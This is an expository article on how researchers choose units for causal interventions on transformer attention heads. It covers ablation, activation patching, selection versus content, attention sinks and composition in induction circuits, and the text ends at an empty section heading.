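# Choosing units for causal intervention in transformer attention circuits such as induction heads

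## How an attention head works and how researchers intervene on it

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which components called attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained network runs internally. To find out what a head does, they change part of its computation while the model is running, leave the rest as it was, and measure how the output changes. The part they change, called the unit of intervention, may be a whole head, a quantity that a head computes, a direction inside such a quantity, several heads together, or a piece of the weights. Choosing among these requires understanding some of the arithmetic of a head.

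### The computation inside a head

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, and every layer then adds to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A standard layer consists of an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities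 of the next token.

Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often experiment on, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

Let x_j be the residual stream at position j when it reaches a head. The head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Each position serves as a destination, which can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, called its sources. For a destination i, the head computes a query, W_Q x_i, and for each source j a key, W_K x_j. The score for each source is the dot product of the query and its key, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the length of these vectors. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives attention weights A_ij that are positive and sum to one, so a higher weight on one source leaves less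 for the rest. For example, if three sources have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each.

The head also computes a value, W_V x_j, for each source. It averages the values using the attention weights, and W_O maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. In one line:

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_k).

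Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this formula separates into two parts. The matrices W_Q and W_K affect only the attention weights, and only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. This product is the QK circuit, which computes selection, meaning where the head attends. The matrices W_O and W_V enter only as the product W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which computes content. The vector W_O W_V x_j is what the head would write to the destination if it put its full weight on source j. Since only the products affect the output, a single coordinate of a query or a value has no fixed meaning. For example, rotating the queries and keys together leaves the attention weights unchanged.

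Real models also normalise the residual stream before each head reads from it, add bias terms, and supply information about position by one of several methods. Elhage and colleagues leave biases and normalisation out of their equations because one can fold nearly all of both into the neighbouring weights. The exception is a rescaling of each vector that varies with the input.

### Why the head is the usual first unit

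An attention layer adds a sum to the residual stream, with one term per head. The original description of the transformer stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the sum, because the matrix can be cut into blocks, one per head. All heads in a layer start from the same input, and none receives another's output before the next layer, so a researcher can replace one head's term without changing the other terms in that layer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, say that this modularity makes systematic causal analysis possible.

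*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units used in such studies, lists among the main attractions of heads that a few hundred are few enough to test one by one. It also lists drawbacks: a head's output is a vector with many dimensions, one head usually plays several roles, and other heads may compensate when a researcher disables one. Heads are also independent only within a layer. Later heads can use an earlier head's output in their own queries, keys or values, which is called composition, so a change to one head carries through the rest of the model.

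### Induction and indirect object identification

In the text "lamp river seven coat lamp", "river" followed the first "lamp", so a model capable of induction gives "river" a higher probability as the next word. More generally, after A B ... A, the model predicts B. Elhage and colleagues found heads in small two-layer models that attend from the second A to the earlier B and raise the probability of B. They named them induction heads. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, these heads helped complete names such as "Dursley", which the model receives as several tokens. The heads also attended to the right places in a stricter test that used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. When the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends mostly to the first position and contributes almost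 nothing.

Induction in this sense is a behaviour that one can observe without examining the model's internals. Saying that a particular head produces it in a particular model is a further, causal claim.

Many experiments on heads use a second task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and measured GPT-2 small's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of cases. The correct name's average probability was only 49 per cent, because the model also gives probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*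 (2026), which also uses IOI as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for GPT-2 small, but it uses a different measure, so this does not contradict the 99.3 per cent figure.

### Ablation

Attention weights are easy to plot, and for some years researchers treated the plots as explanations. Kadem and Zheng recount how two 2019 papers undermined this practice. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could lead to identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended tokens often changed little. Researchers therefore had to change a component to get evidence about what it does.

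Mueller and colleagues put all such experiments into one form, which they take from causal mediation analysis. Let x be the input, m some measure of the output such as the logit difference, and z the unit, which has the value z₁ when the model runs undisturbed. The researcher sets z to another value z₂, lets the model recompute everything that depends on it, and takes the difference:

indirect effect = m(x with z = z₁) − m(x with z set to z₂)

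Ablation is the name for the cases in which z₂ serves to remove the unit's information. The methods differ in where z₂ comes from.

Zero ablation sets the unit's value to zero. Kadem and Zheng credit Michel and colleagues with introducing it for heads in 2019. Applied to each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT, it suggested that most of them contributed little. But testing heads one at a time can understate their importance. If two heads do the same job, removing just one has a small effect, even though removing both has a large one. Zero is also an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues suspected that later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy.

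Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a unit's value with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so what the experiment tests depends on the choice of prompts. They averaged over sentences with the same grammatical templates as IOI but with three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on. They averaged each template separately because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

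Resample ablation replaces a unit's value with its value from a run on an unrelated input. Mueller and colleagues describe it as mean ablation with a sample of one. The model actually produced this value, whereas an average of many vectors may resemble none of them. However, a single sample also contains information from its own input, such as another name, and a result based on one sample is weak evidence.

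All three methods are imprecise. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to the word "dog". Ablating it could make "is" less likely after "the dog", so someone studying grammatical agreement might wrongly conclude that the neuron distinguishes singular from plural.

### Patching and recovery

Patching narrows the question by taking z₂ from a prompt that differs from x in one chosen respect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which has three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the values of the units under study. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but gives one unit its stored value from the clean run. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative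 to "Rome" than in the second run, that unit carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

The experiment cannot detect how the model processes information that the two prompts share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the same Colosseum sentence. Patching from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the language of the text, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates where it handles the landmark. Neither experiment would detect a component that represents only that the answer should be a place.

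Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This shows which units are necessary to maintain the behaviour, whereas patching clean values into the corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda think researchers underrate this difference. If a component C gives the right result only when both A and B do, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the result. If A or B alone is enough for C, restoring either one works and corrupting only one does no harm. In transformers, a head that depends on an earlier head resembles the first case, and redundant heads resemble the second.

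To compare units, researchers put the effect on a common scale. With LD for the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the corrupted prompt's answer,

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a recovery of 1 means it restored the whole difference. Recovery can fall outside this range because some heads make the correct answer less likely. The same formula applies to patches in the other direction, where 1 means the corrupted value did no damage.

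In the IOI task, the clean sentence above can be corrupted by having Mary give the drink, which changes the answer to "John". If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, a patch that brings it to 0, where the model favours neither name, scores a recovery of one half. A patch that damaged the model until it had no preference would also score one half, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

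The method of corruption also affects which heads patching identifies. On IOI, Zhang and Nanda found different sets of heads when they swapped a name, as in this example, than when they added random noise to the vector of the repeated name. Under noise, one early head that normally helps with the task appeared to hurt it. They suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise puts the model into states it never enters on ordinary text. Even with swapped names and the logit difference as the measure, patching one head at a time detected only one of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output.

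### What a clean result leaves open

Before researchers can measure an indirect effect, they must choose the causal unit that the variable z in the formula stands for. The results may not reveal that a unit was poorly chosen. In the journal version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) complain that interpretability researchers often don't explicitly define these units.

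Given the clean prompt "lamp river seven coat lamp", an idealised induction head predicts "river". One way to corrupt the prompt is to replace "river" with "stone". The head attends to the second position in both runs, and only the content there differs. Another way is to swap the first "lamp" with "seven", which gives "seven river lamp coat lamp" and changes the answer to "coat". "River" and "coat" keep their positions, but the head attends to the fourth position instead of the second. If no other component contributes, patching the head's whole output at the last position from the clean run into either corrupted run gives a recovery of 1. For the first pair, this recovery is not evidence that the head found the right position, because selection never changed and the patch restored only content.

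Every intervention on attention requires researchers to choose a unit to change, and the wrong choice can produce a clear numerical result that they misinterpret. Which part of a head, or of a circuit of heads, should they change to learn what it does?

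## Separating where a head attends from what it carries

Selection and content are the obvious candidates for units smaller than a whole head. Elhage and colleagues claim that the two are "completely separable".

In the algebraic argument, the residual stream is a table with one row per position and one column per dimension. The attention weights mix only the rows, while the matrix W_O W_V mixes only the columns, in the same way for every row. The two operations can therefore be applied in either order. Once the attention weights are fixed, what source position j adds at destination position i depends only on x_j and the weight A_ij.

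The algebra guarantees that a researcher can set either the attention weights or the content to any value and keep the other fixed. But both come from the same residual stream, so most changes to a prompt alter both. The algebra also does not imply that training develops them separately, and there is evidence that models learn them jointly.

### Patches smaller than a head

An output patch, the usual experiment on a head, replaces the whole vector that the head adds to the residual stream. A pattern patch replaces only the attention weights for a given destination and applies them to the current run's values. A value patch keeps the current weights and applies them to values from the other run. A researcher can also replace the queries or the keys and let the model recompute the scores and the softmax.

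Patching a query or a row of attention weights can change the head's output at only one destination position. Keys and values are also used by every position after their source, so replacing the value at position 2 changes the head's output there and potentially at every later position. To study the last position alone, a researcher has to replace the value only in that position's weighted sum of values.

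A pattern patch also copies attention weights by position, regardless of which token is there. If one prompt has an extra word near the beginning, a weight that belonged to "river" may be applied to "seven" instead. The positions in the two prompts therefore have to correspond, at least over the text the patch covers.

### The part that belongs to neither factor

Let A be the attention weights and V the content in the corrupted run, and let ΔA and ΔV be the amounts by which the clean run differs. Multiplying out the clean output and subtracting the corrupted one gives

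(A + ΔA)(V + ΔV) − AV = ΔA·V + A·ΔV + ΔA·ΔV

Patching the clean attention pattern into the corrupted run adds ΔA·V to the head's output, where A and V are the corrupted run's pattern and values and Δ means clean minus corrupted. Patching the clean values instead adds A·ΔV. Patching the head's whole output adds both terms plus ΔA·ΔV, which is nonzero only when the pattern and values both change.

A small example shows how large the product can be. Take a head with two sources, and reduce the content of each to a single number by projecting it on the answer direction, the direction in the residual stream that raises the correct answer's logit relative to the alternative's. In the clean run the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the values 4 and 0, so the output is 3.6. In the corrupted run the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the values 1 and 0, which gives 0.2. Combining the weights of either run with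 the values of either run produces four outputs:

| | Clean values (4, 0) | Corrupted values (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights (0.9, 0.1) | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Corrupted weights (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Patching the clean pattern into the corrupted run raises the output from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Patching in the clean values instead raises it to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. Patching both gains 3.4, which is 2.1 more than the two separate gains combined. The extra 2.1 is the product of two changes, because the clean run puts 0.7 more weight on the first source and that source's value is 3 higher. On the recovery scale, the pattern alone scores 0.21 and the values alone score 0.18, so someone who ran only the separate patches might conclude that neither selection nor content matters much.

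Patching corrupted parts into the clean run gives the opposite impression. The corrupted pattern lowers the output from 3.6 to 0.8, a loss of 2.8, and the corrupted values lower it to 0.9, a loss of 2.7. These losses add up to 5.5, more than the whole difference of 3.4, because both include the same 2.1. The same shift in attention changes the output by 0.7 when the source carries little and by 2.8 when it carries a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda described this case for components that depend on each other, but here both components are inside one head.

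Reporting all four outputs is more informative than averaging the two directions. Averaging gives 1.75 for the pattern and 1.65 for the values, which add up to 3.4 only because averaging splits the product term equally, and nothing in the head justifies an equal split. The product term can also be negative, for instance when attention moves away from a source while its content grows.

Carefully chosen prompts can remove the problem, as in the two corruptions of "lamp river seven coat lamp" described earlier. For an idealised induction head, replacing "river" with "stone" makes ΔA zero, so only A·ΔV remains. Exchanging the first "lamp" with "seven" leaves only ΔA·V. Both directions agree for such pairs, but each pair can show the effect of only one of the two factors.

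The attention weights sum to one in both runs, so the changes in ΔA sum to zero, and adding the same vector to every source's content does not change the pattern term, ΔA·V. If all the sources carry the same thing, even a complete rearrangement of attention has no effect. Jain and Wallace observed that very different attention patterns can produce identical predictions, and this is one way that can happen.

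The three terms are exact for the head's own output but approximate for logits and probabilities, because later layers and the final normalisation are not linear.

### Heads where selection matters most

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found heads in which selection accounts for most of the effect. They gave four open models multiple-choice questions that all four could answer, then added a passage arguing for one wrong option. They kept the cases where the passage changed a model's answer to that option. The matching clean prompt had a neutral sentence in place of the passage. In a second task, the model chose the best of four web documents for a query, and one document contained an added instruction to favour that document.

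Sun and colleagues first patched clean outputs into the persuaded run, one component at a time. In each model, one or two middle-layer heads, which they called decision heads, accounted for most of the effect. They then patched only the attention weights from the final token to the answer choices (and, in the second task, to the documents), leaving the values as they were in the persuaded run. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the model's original answer, in percentage points.

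| Decision head | Questions: output | Questions: pattern | Documents: output | Documents: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, layer 17, head 24 | 47.4 | 42.1 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B, layer 29, head 11 | 65.9 | 56.9 | 27.5 | 22.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 27.1 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, head 29 | 28.0 | 19.9 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 24, head 31 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

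On the questions, the pattern alone achieves 71 to 89 per cent of the whole output's effect. On the documents, it achieves at least 83 per cent, and slightly over 100 per cent for two heads. The remaining five points for the Llama head on the questions can't all be attributed to content, because they also include the product term.

The OV circuit explains why the attention pattern is nearly enough. Sun and colleagues found that the tokens of each option already carry that option's identity before the decision head acts on them. When they passed the average vector for each option through the Llama head's OV circuit, the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's output when the model chooses that option. The head copies whichever option it attends to. If the passage hardly changes what the options carry, ΔV is small, and so are the two terms that contain it.

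They also used pattern patches to test whether an earlier attention layer influenced the answer through the decision heads' attention. They paired the persuasive prompt with an almost identical one that did not persuade, replacing the name that the passage promoted with a generic phrase. "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". Patching the output of a single earlier attention layer between the two prompts, at the option tokens, could change the answer.

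To test this, Sun and colleagues recorded the decision heads' attention weights during the earlier patch, then inserted only those weights into an otherwise untouched run. They also repeated the patch with those heads' attention weights frozen at their values from the untouched run. Across 868 prompt pairs in the four models, replaying the recorded weights reproduced a substantial part of the patch's effect, and freezing the weights removed a substantial part of it. Including some other heads from the same layers generally increased both amounts.

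Replay and freezing measure slightly different quantities. At the decision head, replay adds ΔA·V. Freezing removes both ΔA·V and ΔA·ΔV, because the earlier patch still changes the content but the head now weights it by the original attention. The two agree exactly only if the patch leaves the content unchanged.

The direction of the patch also made a large difference when Sun and colleagues patched the whole outputs of eight earlier heads in Gemma-3 12B. Patching from the persuasive prompt to the anonymised one closed 12 per cent of the gap in the correct answer's probability, while patching the other way closed 63 per cent. This intervention involves many more components than two factors in one head, so the figures do not isolate a product term, but they do show that testing only one direction could be misleading.

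### Heads where content matters most

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found that the content a head carries had a larger effect than where it attends in most of the cases they examined. They gave the language model Pythia-410M a string of 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a cue, and measured the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful". Neither word is correct, so the difference measures an arbitrary preference. They wanted to find the heads through which the number of Bs influences this preference.

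Li and colleagues compared strings containing 50 Bs with strings containing 150 in four arrangements: Bs first, Cs first, alternating and random. For each arrangement, they searched for a set of at most 12 heads that removed the effect of the count when set to zero and reproduced it when patched with average outputs from the other count. With the Bs first, setting one of the 384 heads to zero removed 91 per cent of the effect. With the Cs first, setting 12 heads to zero removed 66 per cent.

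They then split the patches for representative heads from each set. Their score, called match, compares the change that a patch produces with the whole effect of the count:

match = 1 − |whole effect − effect of the patch| / |whole effect|

| Arrangement | Pattern only | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Cs first | 0.72 | 0.61 |

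In the first case, the balance of the head's attention moved towards the Bs by 0.42 when there were more of them. Restoring the attention pattern alone achieved a match of only 0.35, even though an attention plot would have made selection look like the explanation.

The two scores sum to more than 1 in every row, and Li and colleagues say they are not an additive decomposition of the effect. Match also falls when a patch overshoots, so a score of 0.88 could mean the patch produced 88 per cent of the effect or 112 per cent.

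The difference from the persuasion study probably comes largely from the prompts. Sun and colleagues kept the answer options fixed and changed the text before them, while Li and colleagues changed the tokens that the heads attend to. With the Bs first, positions 51 to 150 hold Cs in one string and Bs in the other, so half the sources have different content. Whether a head works mainly by selection or by content depends partly on the pair of prompts.

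A high score for content is also weak evidence about what the head itself computes. By the middle of the network, the vector at a B may represent more than the letter B, because earlier layers can add information about the rest of the string. A value patch restores all of that at once, so Li and colleagues' result is compatible with heads that only move a count computed elsewhere.

### Comparing a head with its own average

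Comparing a head with its usual behaviour is one way to depend less on a particular pair of prompts. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average a head's attention between each pair of token types over a corpus. A token type is an entry in the vocabulary, so all occurrences of "October" belong to one type. They use these averages to predict what the head should add in a given text. They call this prediction a mean field and call the head's departure from it the deviation.

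The deviation has two parts. One comes from unusual attention, as when a head attends to a word because that word followed an earlier copy of the current word. The other comes from content that depends on context, as when the vector for "October" contains information that the word alone does not supply. A head can therefore have a large deviation because of where it attends, what it carries or both. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by average deviation, many of the heads that earlier work had linked to learning from context came near the top, along with heads that track position or content.

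An exact split into two parts has to put the product term somewhere. With bars for averages, one possibility is

AV − ĀV̄ = (A − Ā)V̄ + A(V − V̄)

which counts the product as content. Writing (A − Ā)V + Ā(V − V̄) is equally exact and counts it as selection. How much of a deviation one attributes to unusual attention depends on this choice.

Their results on training suggest that the product term matters. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, they replaced every head with its mean field at an early stage of training, and the loss on real text stayed the same. The model and its mean field diverged around the time induction appeared, and the gap widened as attention became correlated with the values it moves. The product term reflects this correlation. Over a large corpus, departures from the average weights and from the average content each cancel out, leaving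 the average of ΔA·ΔV, which is their covariance.

Deviation only measures how unusually a head behaves, and a head can behave unusually without affecting the answer. Adler and colleagues still found it useful for choosing heads to build function vectors, which make a model carry out a task without examples when added to the residual stream. Function vectors built from the heads with the largest deviation worked about as well as those built from heads chosen by patching, and finding the high-deviation heads took a single run of the model.

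### Sources compete for attention

As Elhage and colleagues note, the softmax makes the weight on a source depend on every available source, not just on that source and the destination. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 gave the first source a weight of about 0.79. If a patch raises the second score to 3, the weights become about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. The first source loses two thirds of its weight although its key, its score and the query are unchanged.

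For this reason, a researcher cannot interpret the score for a single source-destination pair on its own. Adding 5 to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, and a score of 2 might go with a weight of 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the other scores in the row. The difference between two scores for the same destination does have a stable meaning, because it determines the ratio of the two weights regardless of the other scores.

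The effect of editing a score also depends on the current attention weight, A. A small edit changes the weight in proportion to A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when A is 0.5 and about 0.01 when A is 0.99. The same edit can therefore redirect a head that splits its attention evenly between two sources but barely affect one that already attends almost entirely to a single source. A null result from patching a score may only mean that the weight was already near 0 or 1.

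Editing the weights directly avoids the softmax competition, but the researcher must then decide whether to rescale the remaining weights. Suppose one source has weight 0.9 and value 4, and another has weight 0.1 and value 2, so the output is 3.8. Setting the first weight to zero leaves 0.2. Keeping the weight and setting the value to zero for that destination would give the same result, so the edit is an ablation of content. If the researcher instead rescales the remaining weight so that the row again sums to one, the output is 2. This is equivalent to removing the source before the softmax, which changes selection. A patch that covers only part of a row requires the same decision.

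The two edits can differ greatly at an attention sink, a position that attracts a large share of attention from many destinations and is often the first token or a special one. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish interventions on a sink's payload, which change its value and keep the attention pattern, from interventions on routing, which set the sink's attention weight to zero and rescale the other weights.

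In one experiment, a model with a single head was trained on a task in which some tokens had to keep their vectors unchanged and others needed an update. Tokens that needed no update gave 99.3 per cent of their attention to a dedicated first position, against 1.2 per cent for the others. The value vector at that position was about 125 times smaller than an ordinary one. Attention weights have to sum to one, so the head avoids writing anything by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero.

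The interventions confirmed this. Setting the sink's value to zero left the trained model's mean squared error unchanged at 0.0187, because the value was already close to zero. Preventing the head from attending to the sink raised the error to 0.144, because tokens that needed no update then received a mixture of ordinary values. Replacing the sink's value with an ordinary one raised the error to 0.500. A researcher who only set the value to zero would have concluded that the position was irrelevant.

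Other sinks carry something. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model in which every position had to add a transformed copy of one selected vector, whose position varied between sequences. In the second layer, setting the selected value to zero raised the error from 0.048 to 3.07, and removing attention to it raised the error to 2.27. These increases show that the sink is necessary but reveal little about what it carries. So they replaced its value with the selected value from another sequence. The error, measured against the answer that would be right for the other sequence's content, fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Substituting an ordinary value from the other sequence disturbed the output just as much but brought it no closer to that answer.

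The same exchange in the first layer reduced the error only from 1.91 to 1.87, although zeroing the value there did even more damage than in the second layer. The first layer's sink was necessary, but it did not carry the content that the model had to distribute. Ablation alone would not have shown this difference between the two layers.

Fesser and colleagues then repeated the tests on sinks in pretrained vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. One group of sinks behaved like the empty position in the single-head model. For another group, zeroing the value or removing the attention substantially changed the representations of the image patches. Replacing the value with the same head's sink value from a different image had a much smaller effect. These sinks add something to many positions, but it seems to be largely the same for every image.

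Induction heads similarly attend to the first position when the current token has not appeared earlier in the context. Zeroing the value at that position would probably have little effect on the head's output in that case, while masking the position would force the head to copy from somewhere else.

### Queries, keys and shared keys

Selection itself has two sides, the query and the key, and a change in both produces another product:

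Δ(q·k) = Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

Patching the query changes which keys the destination position matches, while patching the keys changes how well each source position matches a given query. Either patch alone may fail where patching both succeeds. The softmax then converts the resulting scores into attention weights.

In many current models, researchers also can't patch each head's keys and values separately. These models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Qwen3 4B, for example, has 32 query heads and eight sets of keys and values in each layer, so four heads share each set. Replacing a stored key changes the attention scores of all four heads, and replacing a stored value changes the content they carry. The smallest natural unit for stored keys and values is therefore the group, although queries, attention weights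 and outputs still belong to individual heads.

The two decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in Qwen3 4B are in the same layer and share their keys. When they adjusted these keys along a learned direction, they applied a separate edit for each head. This isolates a head but creates a state that no input could produce, since the unmodified model always gives both heads the same keys. Patching the attention weights of one head avoids giving the two heads different keys, but it doesn't show whether the query or the keys were responsible.

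The most detailed separation of queries, keys and values comes from a model that takes both images and text. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. They patched from a source run into a target run with a different image and question. They built each pair of runs so that every kind of information a patch could move would produce a different answer letter. A patch that moved the request, for instance, would make the model answer the source's question about the target's image.

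This design avoids much of the ambiguity of a recovery score because the letter identifies what moved. A recovery of 0.2 could mean that a patch restored a fifth of the relevant information, or that it slightly disturbed the model in a helpful direction.

Gandikota and colleagues found 16 "binding heads" that act at the word naming the shape. These heads match the request with the image and produce a pointer to the correct panel. Patching their outputs moved the pointer in 85.9 per cent of 500 held-out pairs, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for the same number of random heads from the same layers. They then searched separately for the heads whose queries or keys mattered most, and most of these were also binding heads.

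| Patch at the word naming the shape | What moved to the target run | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The source's request | 81.0% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | The source's arrangement of panels | 83.1% |
| Both together | The pointer to the source's panel | 95.0% |

When the binding heads received the source's image values instead, the answer stayed the same in 95.4 per cent of cases. Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to the values carrying panel locations, which are the same in both images. In the notation used above, ΔV is zero, so A·ΔV is zero however much the model relies on V. A value patch can detect only content that differs between the two runs, so this result does not show that the values are unimportant.

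Patching values had the opposite result at the colon before the answer, where the model has to produce the letter. Gandikota and colleagues kept the queries and keys of 16 other heads, which they called relay heads, and replaced only the values that these heads receive. This moved the pointer in 87.5 per cent of cases. Patching the values from one source token at a time showed where the content came from. Values from the word naming the shape moved the pointer in 47.3 per cent of cases, those from the question mark after it in 9.9 per cent, and those from any other token in at most 0.2 per cent.

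To check that this was the same pointer, they patched the binding heads in one run and copied only the relay heads' values at the word naming the shape into a separate, unedited run. The pointer still moved in 89.0 per cent of cases. When they kept the patch on the binding heads but gave the relay heads their original values, the original answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases. The relay heads received through their values what the binding heads had computed through their queries and keys.

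## How the heads of an induction circuit are joined

In the vision-language model just described, one group of heads received another group's output through its values. In an induction circuit, the later head receives the earlier head's output mainly through its keys, so that output determines where the later head attends.

### From the earlier A to the predicted B

As an example, a model with two attention layers and no MLPs receives the prompt "lamp river seven coat lamp". Here t(lamp) is the input vector for "lamp", OV₁ is the OV circuit of a previous-token head in the first layer, and QK₂ and OV₂ are the QK and OV circuits of an induction head in the second.

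At position 2, the previous-token head attends to position 1 and adds OV₁ t(lamp) to the residual stream. The stream at "river" then holds the token itself and a record of the token before it:

x₂ = t(river) + OV₁ t(lamp)

The same head acts at every position, so at the final "lamp" the stream is x₅ = t(lamp) + OV₁ t(coat).

The induction head computes a query from x₅ and a key from x₂. Leaving out the division by √d_k, the score is x₅ᵀ QK₂ x₂. Each of the two vectors has two parts, so the score is a sum of four terms:

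| | Key part: "river" itself | Key part: record of "lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| Query part: "lamp" itself | t(lamp)ᵀ QK₂ t(river) | t(lamp)ᵀ QK₂ OV₁ t(lamp) |
| Query part: record of "coat" | (OV₁ t(coat))ᵀ QK₂ t(river) | (OV₁ t(coat))ᵀ QK₂ OV₁ t(lamp) |

Induction needs only the upper right term, which compares the current token with the recorded one. If the product QK₂ OV₁ gives a high score when the two tokens match and a low score otherwise, the head attends to whatever followed the earlier copy of the current token. If a match adds 6 to the score and every other term is zero, then with five sources "river" gets a weight of about 0.99. OV₂ then turns the contents of position 2 into an output that raises the logit of "river".

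Elhage and colleagues tested this account on the weights of a two-layer model. They computed the eigenvalues of the matching product and the OV circuit, expressed in terms of tokens. Positive eigenvalues suggest that a matrix maps tokens to themselves, which both matching and copying require. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. The test was not circular, because they had selected these heads by the size of the matching product, which doesn't determine the sign of its eigenvalues. They warn that the statistic is imperfect, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

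### Three kinds of composition

Each of the three channels of composition (queries, keys and values) has its own product of matrices:

| Channel | Product | What the earlier head affects |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | QK₂ᵀ OV₁ | The later head's queries, and so its selection |
| K-composition | QK₂ OV₁ | The later head's keys, and so its selection |
| V-composition | OV₂ OV₁ | The later head's values, and so its content |

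To measure how strongly two heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the product by the sizes of its factors. For K-composition,

composition score = ‖QK₂ OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when the later head reads almost nothing from the directions in which the earlier head writes. Random matrices also score above 0, so they subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

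The first diagram of the two-layer model in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" showed sizeable scores only for K-composition between one previous-token head and the induction heads. A bug, discovered later, had made the code compute a quantity that responds strongly to the previous-token connection and filters out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram kept that connection but added others, and it showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

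The score comes from the weights alone, so it measures a possible connection. It counts every direction the earlier head could write, including ones that ordinary text rarely produces. It doesn't show whether the later head's attention would change, which requires an intervention to test.

Unlike the other two, V-composition produces something that behaves like another head. If one head moves information from position 1 to position 2 and the next moves it from 2 to 5, the pair moves it from 1 to 5. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV circuit is OV₂ OV₁. For example, two previous-token heads in succession attend two tokens back.

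"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tests how much virtual heads matter by removing them from its model. The first run stores all the attention patterns. The second run reuses those patterns and saves each head's output but adds none of it to the residual stream, which leaves only the direct path from a token to the logits. The third run adds the saved outputs instead of newly computed ones, so information can pass through one head but not two. Each further run allows one more head in succession. Allowing two heads reduced the loss only slightly more than allowing one. Fixing the patterns left Q- and K-composition in place, so the result concerns only V-composition, and it was measured only in this small model.

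### The connection as a unit

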